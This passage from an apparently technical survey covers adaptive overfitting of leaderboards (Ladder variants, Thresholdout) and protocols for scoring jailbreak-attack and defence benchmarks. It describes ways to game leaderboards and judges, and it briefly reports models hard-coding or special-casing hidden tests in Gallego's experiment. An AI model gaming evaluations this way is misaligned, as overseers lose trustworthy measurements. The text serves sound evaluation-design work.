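| 1,000 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 million | 920,000 |

The noise is small, with a standard deviation of just under 1 point in every row. The main drawback is the number of items required. A tolerance of 10 points is generous for a leaderboard, and reducing it to 1 point would multiply these figures by at least 100. With only 1,000 items, splitting can guarantee three scores at the 10-point tolerance, while under the noise formula, guaranteeing even one takes more than 6,000 items.

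To test how pessimistic these worst-case guarantees are, Rogers and colleagues designed an attack and ran it on 5,000 items. Against Gaussian noise, the attack produced an error within a factor of 2.5 of their theoretical limit, even with 50,000 queries, so a better proof could not lower that limit much. Against Thresholdout, the error stayed far below the limit, so Thresholdout may be safer than its proof shows, or a better attack may exist.

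Guess and Check is designed to give narrower margins of error when entrants overfit less than the worst case. The organisers split the hidden data into two parts. They use the first part, with any method they like, to guess a score and a margin of error, and then check the guess against the second part. If the two agree closely enough, they release the guess. Otherwise they release a rounded score from the second part, and later guesses need wider margins to pass.

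With 10,000 items in the second part and 95% confidence overall, a simple version of the check needs a margin of at least 2.6 points at the 100th query if no guess has failed. After ten failures, each answered to the nearest point, it needs about 6.9 points. Guess and Check therefore has no fixed budget, but its answers gradually become less precise as guesses fail, and it stops if a failed guess had a margin too narrow for it to guarantee. On what Rogers and colleagues considered a plausible sequence of queries, it beat the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude and outperformed splitting even at modest sample sizes.

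Rogers and colleagues cite a version of Thresholdout that Gossmann and colleagues built in 2018 for evaluating two-class classifiers by AUC. Its guarantees required "unrealistically large" datasets.

### Holdout sets that grow

Most of this theory assumes the organisers collect all their data before the first query. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, proved the first guarantees for a dataset that grows while in use. These guarantees allow entrants to choose when to submit as well as what to submit, and the guaranteed accuracy can improve as items arrive. One term in the error bound is multiplied by the ratio of the dataset's final size to its initial size, so starting with very little data weakens the guarantee.

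Marchant and Rubinstein compared their bound with older ones for a dataset that triples in size, again with a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence. Their bound generally allowed more queries than an older bound applied to a fresh dataset for each batch. But it requires every new item to come from the same distribution as the old ones, a condition that a red-teaming benchmark breaks if it adds harder goals each season.

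Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, gets past the *n*² limit by assuming that the organisers have a program that generates items from a known distribution, and that no item is more than a fixed number of times likelier in the real population than in that distribution. For example, they may know how the inputs arise but not how to label them. The method answers queries from a running summary and corrects the summary only when the holdout data clearly contradict it. Because few corrections are needed, the answers reveal little about the holdout data, and the number of holdout items required grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

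Halving the method's allowed error also requires about 16 times as many items. The method could suit a benchmark that builds its inputs from templates, but nobody has an exact generator for natural photographs or real attackers' requests.

### Conditions on the data

The standard guarantees assume that items are drawn independently from one population. Suppose a benchmark's 1,000 goals are really 200 goals with five paraphrases each. Replacing one underlying goal can then move a score by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, so noise meant to hide a change of 0.1 points is five times too small. Marchant and Rubinstein mention work by Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer that allows weak correlation between items but adds an error term that grows with the strength of the correlation. Organisers can avoid the problem by treating each group of paraphrases as one item.

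Each item must also have a limited influence on the score. Success rates and robust accuracy meet this condition because each item contributes a value between 0 and 1. One extremely expensive goal could change the average cost of a jailbreak by any amount, so the organisers would have to cap the cost per goal before adding noise.

In practice, Thresholdout also needs training and holdout data from the same source. Its accuracy guarantee holds for any training set, but a mismatch wastes the budget. If the public goals are 8 points easier than the hidden ones, almost every honest attack will exceed a 4-point threshold, and a budget of 20 will be gone after about 20 submissions. If the organisers know the size of the difference, they can first subtract it from the training average, because the theorem allows any estimate in place of that average.

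## How do the Ladder and its successors limit what a leaderboard reveals?

A noisy holdout is meant to return an accurate score for every submission, which takes a lot of data. A leaderboard can work with less data because its readers mostly want to know the best result so far. Blum and Hardt based their scoring rule, the Ladder, on this weaker aim.

The Ladder and its successors are judged by their leaderboard error. After each submission, the board shows an estimate of the best population score among all submissions so far, and the leaderboard error is the largest error in that estimate over the whole contest. The board never has to report how well a mediocre submission did, so the limit of about *n*² adaptive queries for boards that score every submission doesn't apply.

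### The update rule

The organisers choose a step size η, and the Ladder handles each submission in three steps:

1. It computes the submission's score on the holdout set.
2. If that score beats the number on display by more than η, the board shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise the board shows the old number again.

With a step of one percentage point, six submissions might go as follows.

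| Submission | Measured score | Score it has to beat | Board shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | none | 61% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 62% | 61% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 62% | 61% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 63% | 62% |
| 6 | 64.6% | 63% | 65% |

The entrant sees 61% after both the second and the third submission, even though one scored lower than the first and the other scored higher. A majority vote over random guesses depends on knowing which guesses scored above average, and the Ladder hides most of that information.

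Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, points out that the rounding makes the margin redundant. A simpler board could show the best score so far, rounded to the nearest η, with much the same guarantee. This board would have moved to 62% at the third submission.

Showing exact ranks instead of scores does not make a leaderboard safe. Zheng describes an entrant who uses two accounts to submit two lists of labels that differ in only one label. The list with the correct label ranks higher, and by repeating this the entrant can reach a perfect score. A safe leaderboard therefore has to show some entries with slightly different scores as tied.

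### Counting the possible histories

The Ladder's guarantee comes from counting possible score histories, the same argument used to bound overfitting with exact scores. On *n* items, *k* exact scores allow up to (*n* + 1)^*k* histories, which is far too many for a good bound.

The Ladder allows far fewer possible score histories than exact scores do. The displayed number never falls, and every rise is at least η, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it can rise only about 1/η times. A history is determined by when each rise happened and what number the board then showed. Each rise has at most *k* possible times and about 1/η possible numbers, so there are roughly (*k*/η)^(1/η) histories in all. Blum and Hardt's careful count is (4*k*/η)^(1/η + 2). For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items, exact scores allow about 10^3000 histories, while a Ladder with a step of 5 points allows about 10^108.

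Applying the union bound to these histories gives

P(some submission's score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 × (4*k*/η)^(1/η + 2) × exp(−2ε²*n*).

If no score is off by more than ε, the displayed number is within ε + η of the best population score, since the margin and the rounding add at most η. A larger step increases η but lowers ε, because it leaves fewer histories. Ignoring constants, ε is about √(log(*k*/η) / (η*n*)). Setting this equal to η gives η³ ≈ log(*kn*)/*n*, so the leaderboard error is of order

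(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

The table shows what the full formula gives for a leaderboard whose displayed number must be within 10 points of the true value, with 95% confidence over the whole contest. The middle column repeats the figures for a noisy holdout that scores every submission.

| Adaptive submissions | Items needed to score every submission, with noise | Items needed by the Ladder |
|---|---|---|
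| 100 | 80,000 | 34,000 |
| 1,000 | 270,000 | 43,000 |
| 10,000 | 920,000 | 51,000 |

The Ladder's error bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point over 1,000 submissions would take nearly 50 million items. With only 1,000 items, the guarantee is about 36 points, which is too loose to be useful. The Ladder may still protect a small leaderboard in practice, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does.

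Blum and Hardt also proved that no scoring rule can get the leaderboard error below order √(log *k* / *n*), even when entrants fix every submission in advance. Their proof considers one slightly better entry among *k* − 1 equal ones. A smaller leaderboard error would always reveal the better entry, but *n* items don't contain enough information to identify it every time.

### Several accounts and several teams

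A contest has many entrants, so the leaderboard has to show more than one score. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each team, or one for each rank on the board. One Ladder per team is simpler, but it is safe only if nobody opens extra accounts.

Zheng worked out that if an entrant has *M* accounts, the error is of order (*M* log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), so the number of items needed for a given error grows in proportion to *M*. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Honest teams can cause the same problem if they see and learn from one another's displayed scores and submissions. In the theory, 20 such teams count as one entrant with 20 accounts.

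### A version with no step size to choose

Organisers may not know in advance what step size will suit a whole contest. *Leaderboards*, a set of lecture notes by So (2017), explains that a large step makes the board insensitive to improvements, while a small one may make it respond to differences that aren't statistically significant. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a parameter-free Ladder that sets the margin from the data.

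The parameter-free Ladder compares each new submission with the current record holder item by item. If *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, the new submission must beat the record by more than *s*/√*n*, the standard error of the difference. On 1,000 items, the required gap is about 0.6 points if the two classifiers disagree on 4% of items and about 2 points if they disagree on 40%. Similar entries rightly get credit for smaller improvements, because chance produces smaller gaps between them.

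Blum and Hardt's *Ladder.jl* code includes an example with six labels. The first submission gets two right, so the board returns an error rate of 67%. A submission with three right also gets 67%. One with four right counts as a significant improvement, so the board returns 33%.

This version has no supporting proof. The test lets through roughly 15% of changes that make no real difference, doesn't correct for repeated use, and assumes that submissions don't depend on the holdout set. Zheng found a way to exploit it by changing two labels at a time. Correcting two labels raises the score by 2/*n*, which exceeds the required margin of about 1.4/*n* for a change that affects only two items, so the board confirms every corrected pair.

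### Two experiments

Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free Ladder against their own majority-vote attack on the simulated board with 4,000 public labels. They adapted the attack to keep only the random labellings that raised the displayed score, since the Ladder reveals nothing useful about the others. The error in the final score was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random labellings.

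The attack fails because records soon become rare. Out of 1,000 random labellings, an ordinary board shows which ones scored above average, about 500 of them. On average, only seven or eight would set a new record, even if no minimum margin were required, and a vote among so few gains very little.

Blum and Hardt's other experiment tested whether the Ladder would disrupt a normal contest. They rescored the submissions to Kaggle's photo quality contest with the Ladder and compared the two sets of rankings. Among the top ten on the private board, the entries in 6th and 8th place swapped. On the public board, the three entries in 5th to 7th place moved. These changes are too small to matter, because when the researchers compared the public leader with each of the next nine entries on the private data, only the 8th and 9th differed significantly from it.

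This contest had shown almost no overfitting to begin with, so it could show only that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that the Ladder helps comes from the simulated attack.

### How an entrant can keep setting records

The majority vote stops gaining information because random labellings no longer set records. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows a way around this. An entrant who already knows the labels of some easy items deliberately gets many of them wrong at first, then corrects a few more in each submission while guessing at random on the hard items. The corrections make each submission beat the last record, so the board publishes its score. The entrant then subtracts the easy items' known contribution to learn how well the random guesses did.

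A Ladder with step η allows about 1/η of these submissions. A majority vote over that many random labellings gains about √(1/(η*n*)), which matches the error term in the Ladder's proof apart from the logarithm. The cube root therefore reflects a real limit of the method, not just a loose proof. Hardt extends this to every board he calls "faithful", meaning that whenever the board updates, the number it shows is probably very close to the measured score. The error of a faithful board cannot shrink faster than 1/*n*^(1/3), and both versions of the Ladder are faithful.

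An earlier paper, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), also concluded that the Ladder reveals too much by publishing the score of the best model so far. The paper's variant, LadderBoot, instead publishes an estimate from a random resample of the holdout items. Hardt notes that this amounts to adding noise and can help, but has no better guarantee than the Ladder.

### The Shaky Ladder

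The Shaky Ladder is Hardt's own remedy. It uses the same noisy comparison as Thresholdout, with the current record in place of the training score:

1. It adds random noise to the new submission's score and to the threshold it has to beat.
2. If the noisy score wins by more than the step size, the board shows the measured score plus fresh noise, and the algorithm draws new noise for the threshold.
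3. Otherwise the board shows the old number again.

Its leaderboard error is of order 1/*n*^0.4, ignoring logarithms. The exponent comes from balancing noise against drift. If a single update has privacy loss *p*, the noise and the step size must be about 1/(*pn*), so there can be at most about *pn* updates. The total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of updates, so it is about *p*√(*pn*). By the transfer theorem, measured scores can drift from population scores by roughly the same amount. The error is smallest when the drift equals the noise, which happens at *p* = *n*^(−0.6), where both are *n*^(−0.4).

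Halving the error takes eight times as many items with the Ladder and about 5.7 times as many with the Shaky Ladder. For submissions fixed in advance, it takes four times as many.

The improvement is only in the growth rate. With a million items and 1,000 submissions, the settings and constants in Hardt's proof give an error bound of more than 40 points, while the original Ladder's formula gives 3.5 points. Hardt chose the settings to prove the theorem and says they may not suit practical use.

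In his simulations, less noise was enough to remove most of the majority vote's gain. Noise three times as large as the random spread of the scores did so, and by a simple calculation it should remove about two thirds of the gain. That much noise is 1.5 points on a board with 10,000 items, which many organisers could accept, and nearly 5 points on one with 1,000.

### Why it is hard to do better

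Nobody has closed the gap between 1/*n*^0.4 and the theoretical limit of about 1/*n*^0.5. Hardt explains why by showing that a very accurate leaderboard could be turned into a method for answering general queries.

The method resembles the attack on the Ladder. To answer an arbitrary query, the analyst encodes it as a submission and adds a known bonus, raising the bonus until the submission sets a record. The board must then report an accurate number, and subtracting the bonus gives the answer. Each query uses only a small part of the scale. A board that is accurate to within α/2 for 1/α² submissions can therefore be used to answer about 1/(3α) adaptive queries to within α.

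The most accurate known method for answering general queries has an error of about *k*^(1/4)/√*n*. For *n*^0.4 queries, that is 1/*n*^0.4, the same as the Shaky Ladder's error. Any more accurate leaderboard would also improve on that method, which researchers had been trying to do for years. Hardt conjectured that 1/*n*^0.5 is achievable, and in September 2026 Allouah and Duchi still listed the gap as open.

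### When many entries can be best

All these rules define "best" by a single score. Many boards report several criteria, and users who weigh them differently will choose different winners. Allouah and Duchi studied a board on which users can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of *d* criteria. If *d* is fixed, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows with log *k*, as it does with a single score. Once *d* reaches a large enough multiple of log *k*, the number grows with √*k*, as it does when a board must answer *k* arbitrary queries. Between these extremes, the effect of adaptivity on the number of items needed grows exponentially with *d*.

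This is because more criteria allow more entries to become best. The example has three entries and two criteria. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Entry | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

When B arrives, it beats A by 10 points under equal weights. C then beats both by at least 30 points for a user who cares only about criterion 2, so every entry sets a record for some user. With a single equally weighted score, C would not have set a record, and the Ladder would have revealed nothing about it.

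Frontier capacity is the largest number of score profiles that can arrive one after another so that each beats all earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some allowed weighting. With a single score and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11, because the best error rate can fall from 100% to 0% in at most ten steps. If users may rank by any one of *d* criteria but may not mix them, the capacity is 1 + 10*d*. If they may mix criteria freely, it can grow exponentially with *d*.

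Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of items needed is at least on the order of the square root of the frontier capacity or √*k*, whichever is smaller. They construct a sequence of profiles that each become best in turn, and embed one adaptive query in each. Every submission sets a record under its own weighting, so the leaderboard has to reveal the answer to every query. The result holds even when all the weightings are fixed in advance.

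Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't help much either. An entrant can submit the query alongside a second entry whose score is already known and see which one wins. With a few such comparisons, the entrant can find the hidden score by binary search, so the √*k* growth remains.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a version of the Ladder for several criteria. It keeps a list of profiles that have been best for someone, starting with a dummy entry that has the worst possible score on every criterion.

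1. For each new submission, the Frontier Ladder computes the score on every criterion.
2. It finds the weighting under which the submission would beat the listed profiles by the largest amount.
3. It compares that amount with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison.
4. If the amount is too small, it discards the submission and leaves the list alone.
5. If the amount is large enough, it adds noise to each of the submission's scores and puts the noisy profile on the list.
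6. It answers the user's request with the best score on the list under the user's weighting.

Step 2 searches all the allowed weightings because users' requests change. Suppose the list already has an entry that is perfect on the first criterion and useless on the second, and a new entry with the opposite strengths arrives while a user is asking about the first criterion. A rule that checked only that request would discard the new entry, even though the next user might ask about the second criterion.

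Each addition to the list needs a clear improvement under some weighting, so the frontier capacity limits how many additions are possible and therefore how much the board reveals. For a small fixed number of criteria, this gives the log *k* growth. When the capacity is very large, the organisers do better to ignore the geometry and add noise to every answer, which needs about √*k* items.

The constants in the paper's general limit on capacity are discouragingly large for real boards. With two criteria and a tolerance of 10 points, the limit still permits about 160,000 additions, far more than the number of submissions most boards will ever receive. The paper leaves open whether a simpler and more efficient method could work at realistic sample sizes.

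### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see how much several criteria could matter on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four benchmarks. They chose two language models that tended to fail on different prompts and built thousands of "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one model or the other by a fixed random rule. They submitted the routers, kept those that the feedback favoured, and combined them by majority vote into one final router. (This is the same vote as the one between attack methods A and B, with models in place of attacks.)

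One study compared two kinds of leaderboard feedback for routers. The single-score board revealed a router's overall score only when that score set a record. The Pareto board revealed a router's scores on all criteria, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Both boards follow the Ladder in reporting only the best results, but they omit its margin and rounding.

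In each of 250 trials, the researchers randomly split the test items into a set for leaderboard scoring and a held-out set that they used only at the end. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the genuine models on the leaderboard's items but not on the held-out items. The score gap is the largest difference at any point between the best published score and the best score on the held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap, which one trial in ten exceeded.

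| Benchmark | Criteria | Items on the board | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.36 | 3.86 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.54 | 7.22 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.62 | 2.00 |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.93 | 3.48 |
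| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.36 | 4.14 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, which had 68 genuine models, the final router under Pareto feedback had an average rank of 1.3 on the leaderboard and 5.7 on the held-out items.

The single-score figures are high given that the board published the scores of only about two random routers per trial on three of the benchmarks, and almost none on HELM Lite. A router that sets a record among thousands of random ones is very likely to be lucky, so one or two published scores can be enough to find a false winner. Ordinary chance also accounts for part of every gap, especially on LiveBench, where the board had only 204 items.

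The Pareto board, which shows only undominated entries, published far more. It revealed about 3% of the random routers on HELM Capabilities, which has five criteria, and about 40% on HELM Lite, which has ten. The rule is a weak restriction when there are many criteria, because a router is then often better than each earlier entry on at least one of them.

The researchers constructed these attacks, choosing pairs of models that suited the purpose and sending 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. They say the results don't show how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But the results do weaken one argument, made for leaderboards with a single score, that researchers can safely reuse a benchmark if they respond only to clear improvements on the best entry.

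### Breaking results down by attack, harm and model

Attack boards seldom publish just one number. They may list success rates by attack type, harm category and target, so an attack can rank first on privacy requests, or against one company's model, without leading overall. Each column adds a criterion for ranking attacks, and readers who combine columns add their own weightings.

Breaking results down by category also means that each score is based on fewer items. On 1,000 items, luck alone gave the best of 100 equally good entries about four extra points. If those items are split into ten equal categories, each category has only 100 items, and luck should give its leader about 12.5 extra points.

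Organisers can reduce the leakage by letting users rank by single categories but not by mixtures. With ten categories and a margin of 5 points, the frontier capacity is then 201. The organisers would have to publish only the best score in each category, because full profiles would let readers work out any mixture. But a company that cares equally about privacy and fraud could no longer use the board to find the best attack for its own tests. Allouah and Duchi see this as a general tension, in which a benchmark may become harder to reuse as it becomes useful for more decisions.

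Even a perfect Ladder would protect only the hidden items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, distinguishes the test set from the distribution that produced it, and points out that a developer can specialise in the distribution without seeing any of the test items. On a leaderboard that ranks attacks, an entrant could learn that most of the hidden goals are requests for code and tune an attack to such requests. The gain would carry over to new goals from the same source but might disappear on any others.

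### What happens to small real gains

A margin that hides lucky improvements also hides real ones of the same size. Suppose an attack scores exactly 61% on a board with a one-point step, and the entrant makes three changes that each add 0.4 points. The board still shows 61% after the first two changes and moves only after the third. An entrant who drops every change that doesn't raise the displayed score will discard the first two and never reach the combined gain. On a board with 1,000 goals, each of those changes broke four more goals, and each new break could be a weakness the target's developer would want to know about.

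Allouah and Duchi measured this tradeoff by adding a margin to both their boards. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut the rate of false winners from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced it further. But as the margin grew towards 20 points, the published scores on three of the four benchmarks became less accurate again under Pareto feedback, because the board did not publish some useful updates.

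The right margin therefore depends on how far apart the real entries are. The first two defences on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 board are less than a point apart, so a Ladder with a one-point step might never have shown which was ahead.

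## How should an adversarial benchmark be scored?

A good scoring system gives attackers enough freedom to find real weaknesses but gives entrants too little feedback to fit their entries to the test. Organisers have tried several rules for this, most commonly a sealed set of test items that they use only once, after entrants have stopped making changes.

### Sealed finals in image contests

At the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS), Google Brain ran a contest for attacks on image classifiers and defences against those attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Entrants received 1,000 practice images and could enter three optional development rounds scored on those images. Only the final round counted, and it used 5,000 secret images that the organisers had collected themselves, partly to stop entrants from overfitting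 to a familiar dataset.

The sealed images removed the benefit of tuning to the practice set, but the scoring rule had another weakness. It ranked defences by average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against the attack that hurt it most. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th.

The next year's contest scored defences by their worst case. Under the rules in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the organisers found the smallest change to each image that let any of the five leading attacks fool the defence, then took the median over the images. Attacks could query a defence 1,000 times per image, whereas in 2017 they could not query it at all. A team could submit once a day in each track. The organisers planned to score these entries on 200 validation images, pick new leaders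 every few weeks using fresh secret images, and then rescore every entry against those leaders. A final set of 500 images, unused in earlier rounds, would decide the winners. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by entrants who came second in one of the attack tracks, confirms the use of secret images and the query limit.

A daily limit still allows a lot of feedback. One team could have received about 120 scores in each track over the planned four months. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the winning defenders' paper, reports about 2,000 submissions in total. The sealed final prevented entrants from using this feedback to fit the images that decided the contest. But to save computing time, the organisers planned to drop half the entries after testing them on only ten images, so a good entry could be eliminated by bad luck.

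A sealed set also has to be hard to reconstruct. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that used a separate part of its test set for each of three stages and ended with people scoring attacks on 5,000 private images. But all the images came from ImageNet's public validation set, so entrants could practise on the whole pool even though they didn't know which images the organisers had chosen.

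### Rules on standing leaderboards

HarmBench, the standard set of harmful requests, separates validation behaviours, which researchers may use for tuning, from test behaviours. Both lists are public, so the separation depends on researchers choosing not to tune on the test behaviours.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. The same document says developers may publish only results from the official test. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and the consortium then divided them between practice and official use. If the split was random, a large gap between a model's practice and official scores would suggest overfitting, provided the same judge scored both.

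Developers can still tune a model to the judge's quirks, because the online practice test uses the same private judge as the official test. In AILuminate's jailbreak test, MLCommons applies widely known attacks and reports how far they lower the share of acceptable responses, so the test doesn't cover new attacks.

By default, a model is eligible for the data company Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards only the first time its developer has any model tested on the prompts, because developers of hosted models can log the prompts they receive (*Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024). Scale makes exceptions for major launches, but greys out those entries and notes the risk of overfitting. The rule stops a developer from improving its rank by resubmitting, but it also means the board can't be used to track a developer's progress until Scale replaces the prompts.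 Scale planned to refresh its boards several times a year.

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a SEAL leaderboard that Scale has since retired, tested models with 1,000 prompts written by ten professional red-teamers. It lists between 8 and 20 seriously harmful responses for each of the top six models, with margins of error of 8 to 11, so the test was too small to rank them. Every model also received the same prompts, so the leaderboard could not measure how a model would cope with an attacker who adapted to that model.

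*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes Gray Swan's plan to keep its Agent Red Teaming benchmark as a private leaderboard and update it through new contests. After a later contest, Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to provide quarterly updates with new scenarios and current models. Regular replacement limits how long entrants can learn from one test and keeps the attacks from going out of date. But if a new quarter's scenarios are harder, attack success rates will fall even if no model has improved. The organisers would have to rerun some old entries to tell whether the scenarios or the models had changed the rates.

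### A protocol for ranking attacks

The protocol below combines these rules with a Ladder-style board. It assumes that the organisers have randomly divided about 2,000 independent goals into a hidden set and a sealed set.

1. Publish the source of the goals, the definition of success, the number of attempts allowed and the way attempts combine into a score.
2. Release practice goals, practice targets and a practice judge. Let entrants make as many attempts as they like and see every response and verdict.
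3. Collect each submission as code and run it on 1,000 hidden goals, with hidden targets and a different judge. The code may make 20 attempts at each goal and then nominates one response for judging.
4. Show one overall score for each team, and update it only when a new submission beats it by at least 3 percentage points.
5. Close submissions and choose 20 finalists, with no more than one from each team.
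6. Run each finalist once on the 1,000 sealed goals, first against the same hidden targets and then against new ones. Have people judge the nominated responses without knowing which entry produced them.
7. Rank the finalists by their human-judged scores on the sealed goals. Also score the first of those runs with the board's judge, and publish the gap between that score and the last score on the hidden goals.
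8. Move the used goals to the practice set and write new ones for the next season.

Step 1 follows from the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Steps 2 and 3 separate the attacker's search from the entrant's tuning. The submitted code sees the target's response to each of its 20 attempts and can adapt, as a real attacker would, but the entrant sees only the leaderboard. The organisers must run the code in isolation so that it can't send the goals back to the entrant.

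Nominating one response limits the damage from judge errors, because a judge that scored all 20 would have 20 chances to accept a failed attempt by mistake. Dziemian and colleagues report that participants in Gray Swan's contest similarly saw the target's response to each of about 272,000 attempts but asked for a verdict on only about 68,000.

Letting attackers practise before scored attempts also has a precedent. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which attackers tried to extract a secret from a defended language model. They could practise on the defences without limit, then had a restricted number of interactions in the scored phase. The defences stayed the same, so the contest measured how well attackers did against defences they had already studied, whereas hidden targets measure whether a method works on unfamiliar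 defences.

The hidden goals should also be hard to guess. Gallego advises organisers to check their public documents for clues and to avoid choosing hidden items from a short, well-known list. Two of the hidden tests in his experiment caught overfitted programs because they used grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide, while the models had guessed powers of two. On an attack board, a new scenario is harder to prepare for than another request from a published list of harms. Written bans on special-casing had little effect in the same experiment. One task banned hard-coding a certain value, so the winning program read the value at run time and then switched to a special method.

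The gap in step 7 compares two scores from the same judge and the same targets, so a change of judge or targets can't explain it. Some of the gap will still come from luck, because the organisers chose finalists for their high scores. The gap is also noisy. For a single entry scoring near 50%, the difference between scores on two sets of 1,000 goals has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of 3 points would be weak evidence of overfitting.

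### A protocol for ranking defences

A leaderboard for defences needs the same hidden and sealed inputs, plus stronger attacks. The organisers can start with a public pool of attacks and, as AutoAttack does, count a defence as successful on an input only if every attack in the pool fails on it. This is stricter than the worst-case figures from the 2017 contest, which were based on the single most damaging attack against each defence.

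Designers will tune their defences to a public pool, so the organisers should keep some attacks sealed until the final. Similarly, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models and deliberately held some attacks back. The organisers should also commission specialists to attack each finalist, with full access to the defence and a fixed amount of time and computing power. Designers can't prepare for these attacks, because the specialists create them after the defence is final.

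The organisers then add every successful new attack to the pool and rerun all the old entries against it. Suppose an old defence resisted 60% of inputs under 20 attacks, and a new defence resists 55% under 25. The five added attacks might lower the old defence's score to 50%, below the new one's. The 2018 image contest planned to rescore entries regularly for this reason.

A growing pool also gives the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. People should therefore check at least one apparent success for each goal before the organisers count it as a break.

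These steps reduce the largest known error in defence scores, which comes from attacks that are too weak, but they can't certify that a defence is robust. The organisers can draw test inputs at random from a defined source and use statistics to estimate how well the result should carry over to new inputs from that source, but they can't sample randomly from all the attacks that people may one day invent. A larger pool of attacks makes an undiscovered weakness less likely, but no formula gives the remaining probability.

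The published result should state the test conditions, for example "62% of inputs resisted 40 known attacks and 200 hours of specialist work". FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The leaderboard's main cost estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expert work increased the number of universal jailbreaks found tenfold.

### How many goals are enough?

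For a sealed set, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of error that covers all the finalists at once. With 20 finalists and 95% confidence, the half-width is

√(ln(800) / (2*n*)),

which is 5.8 points for 1,000 independent goals and 28.6 points for 41. These margins hold for any population, and the usual normal approximation lowers them only to 4.8 and 24 points.

Blum and Hardt's theory suggests a Ladder step of *C* × (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions on *n* goals, where *C* is a constant. With *C* set to 1 and 1,000 submissions on 1,000 goals, the step is about 24 points, so the leaderboard could show only about five different scores.

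| Independent goals | Sealed set: half-width for 20 finalists | Ladder: step for 1,000 submissions, with *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 28.6 points | 64 points |
| 200 | 12.9 points | 39 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 24 points |
| 5,000 | 2.6 points | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 12 points |

The 3-point step in the protocol comes from a simpler calculation. If a team's old and new versions get different results on 20% of 1,000 goals, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A 3-point improvement is about twice that, so it is a reasonable signal to an ordinary entrant. The step doesn't guarantee protection against a determined entrant, but the sealed final does, because its margin stays the same however many scores entrants have seen.

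A sealed set is better when a contest has an end date and the organisers can obtain new goals for the next one. With 5,000 independent goals, they could hold 20 finals of 250 goals each. The half-width that holds for all 400 finalists at once would be 13.9 points, slightly below the Ladder's 15-point step with all 5,000 goals. A reusable set is better when entrants need scores all year and new items are too expensive to replace regularly. It can also provide feedback before a sealed final, as it does in this protocol.

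Even a sealed score slightly overstates the winner's performance. If the 20 finalists were equally good and their results independent, the highest score on 1,000 goals would be about 3 points too high on average. The 5.8-point margin allows for this. If the leading scores are close, the organisers can compare finalists goal by goal, which removes variation due to differences in goal difficulty. If two finalists get different results on 20% of goals, a lead of about 5 points would be significant after correcting for all 190 possible pairs.

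Feedback during the contest is harder to keep safe. Gallego proved a bound that depends on the number of bits of information that the organisers release, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With *b* bits and 95% confidence, the measured score exceeds the population score by at most

√(((*b* + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / (2*n*)).

The table applies it to 20 submissions on 1,000 goals.

| What entrants learn from each submission | Total bits | Largest guaranteed inflation |
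|---|---|---|
| Whether it beat the current best | 20 | 9 points |
| Its exact score | about 200 | 27 points |
| The result on every goal | 20,000 | no useful limit |

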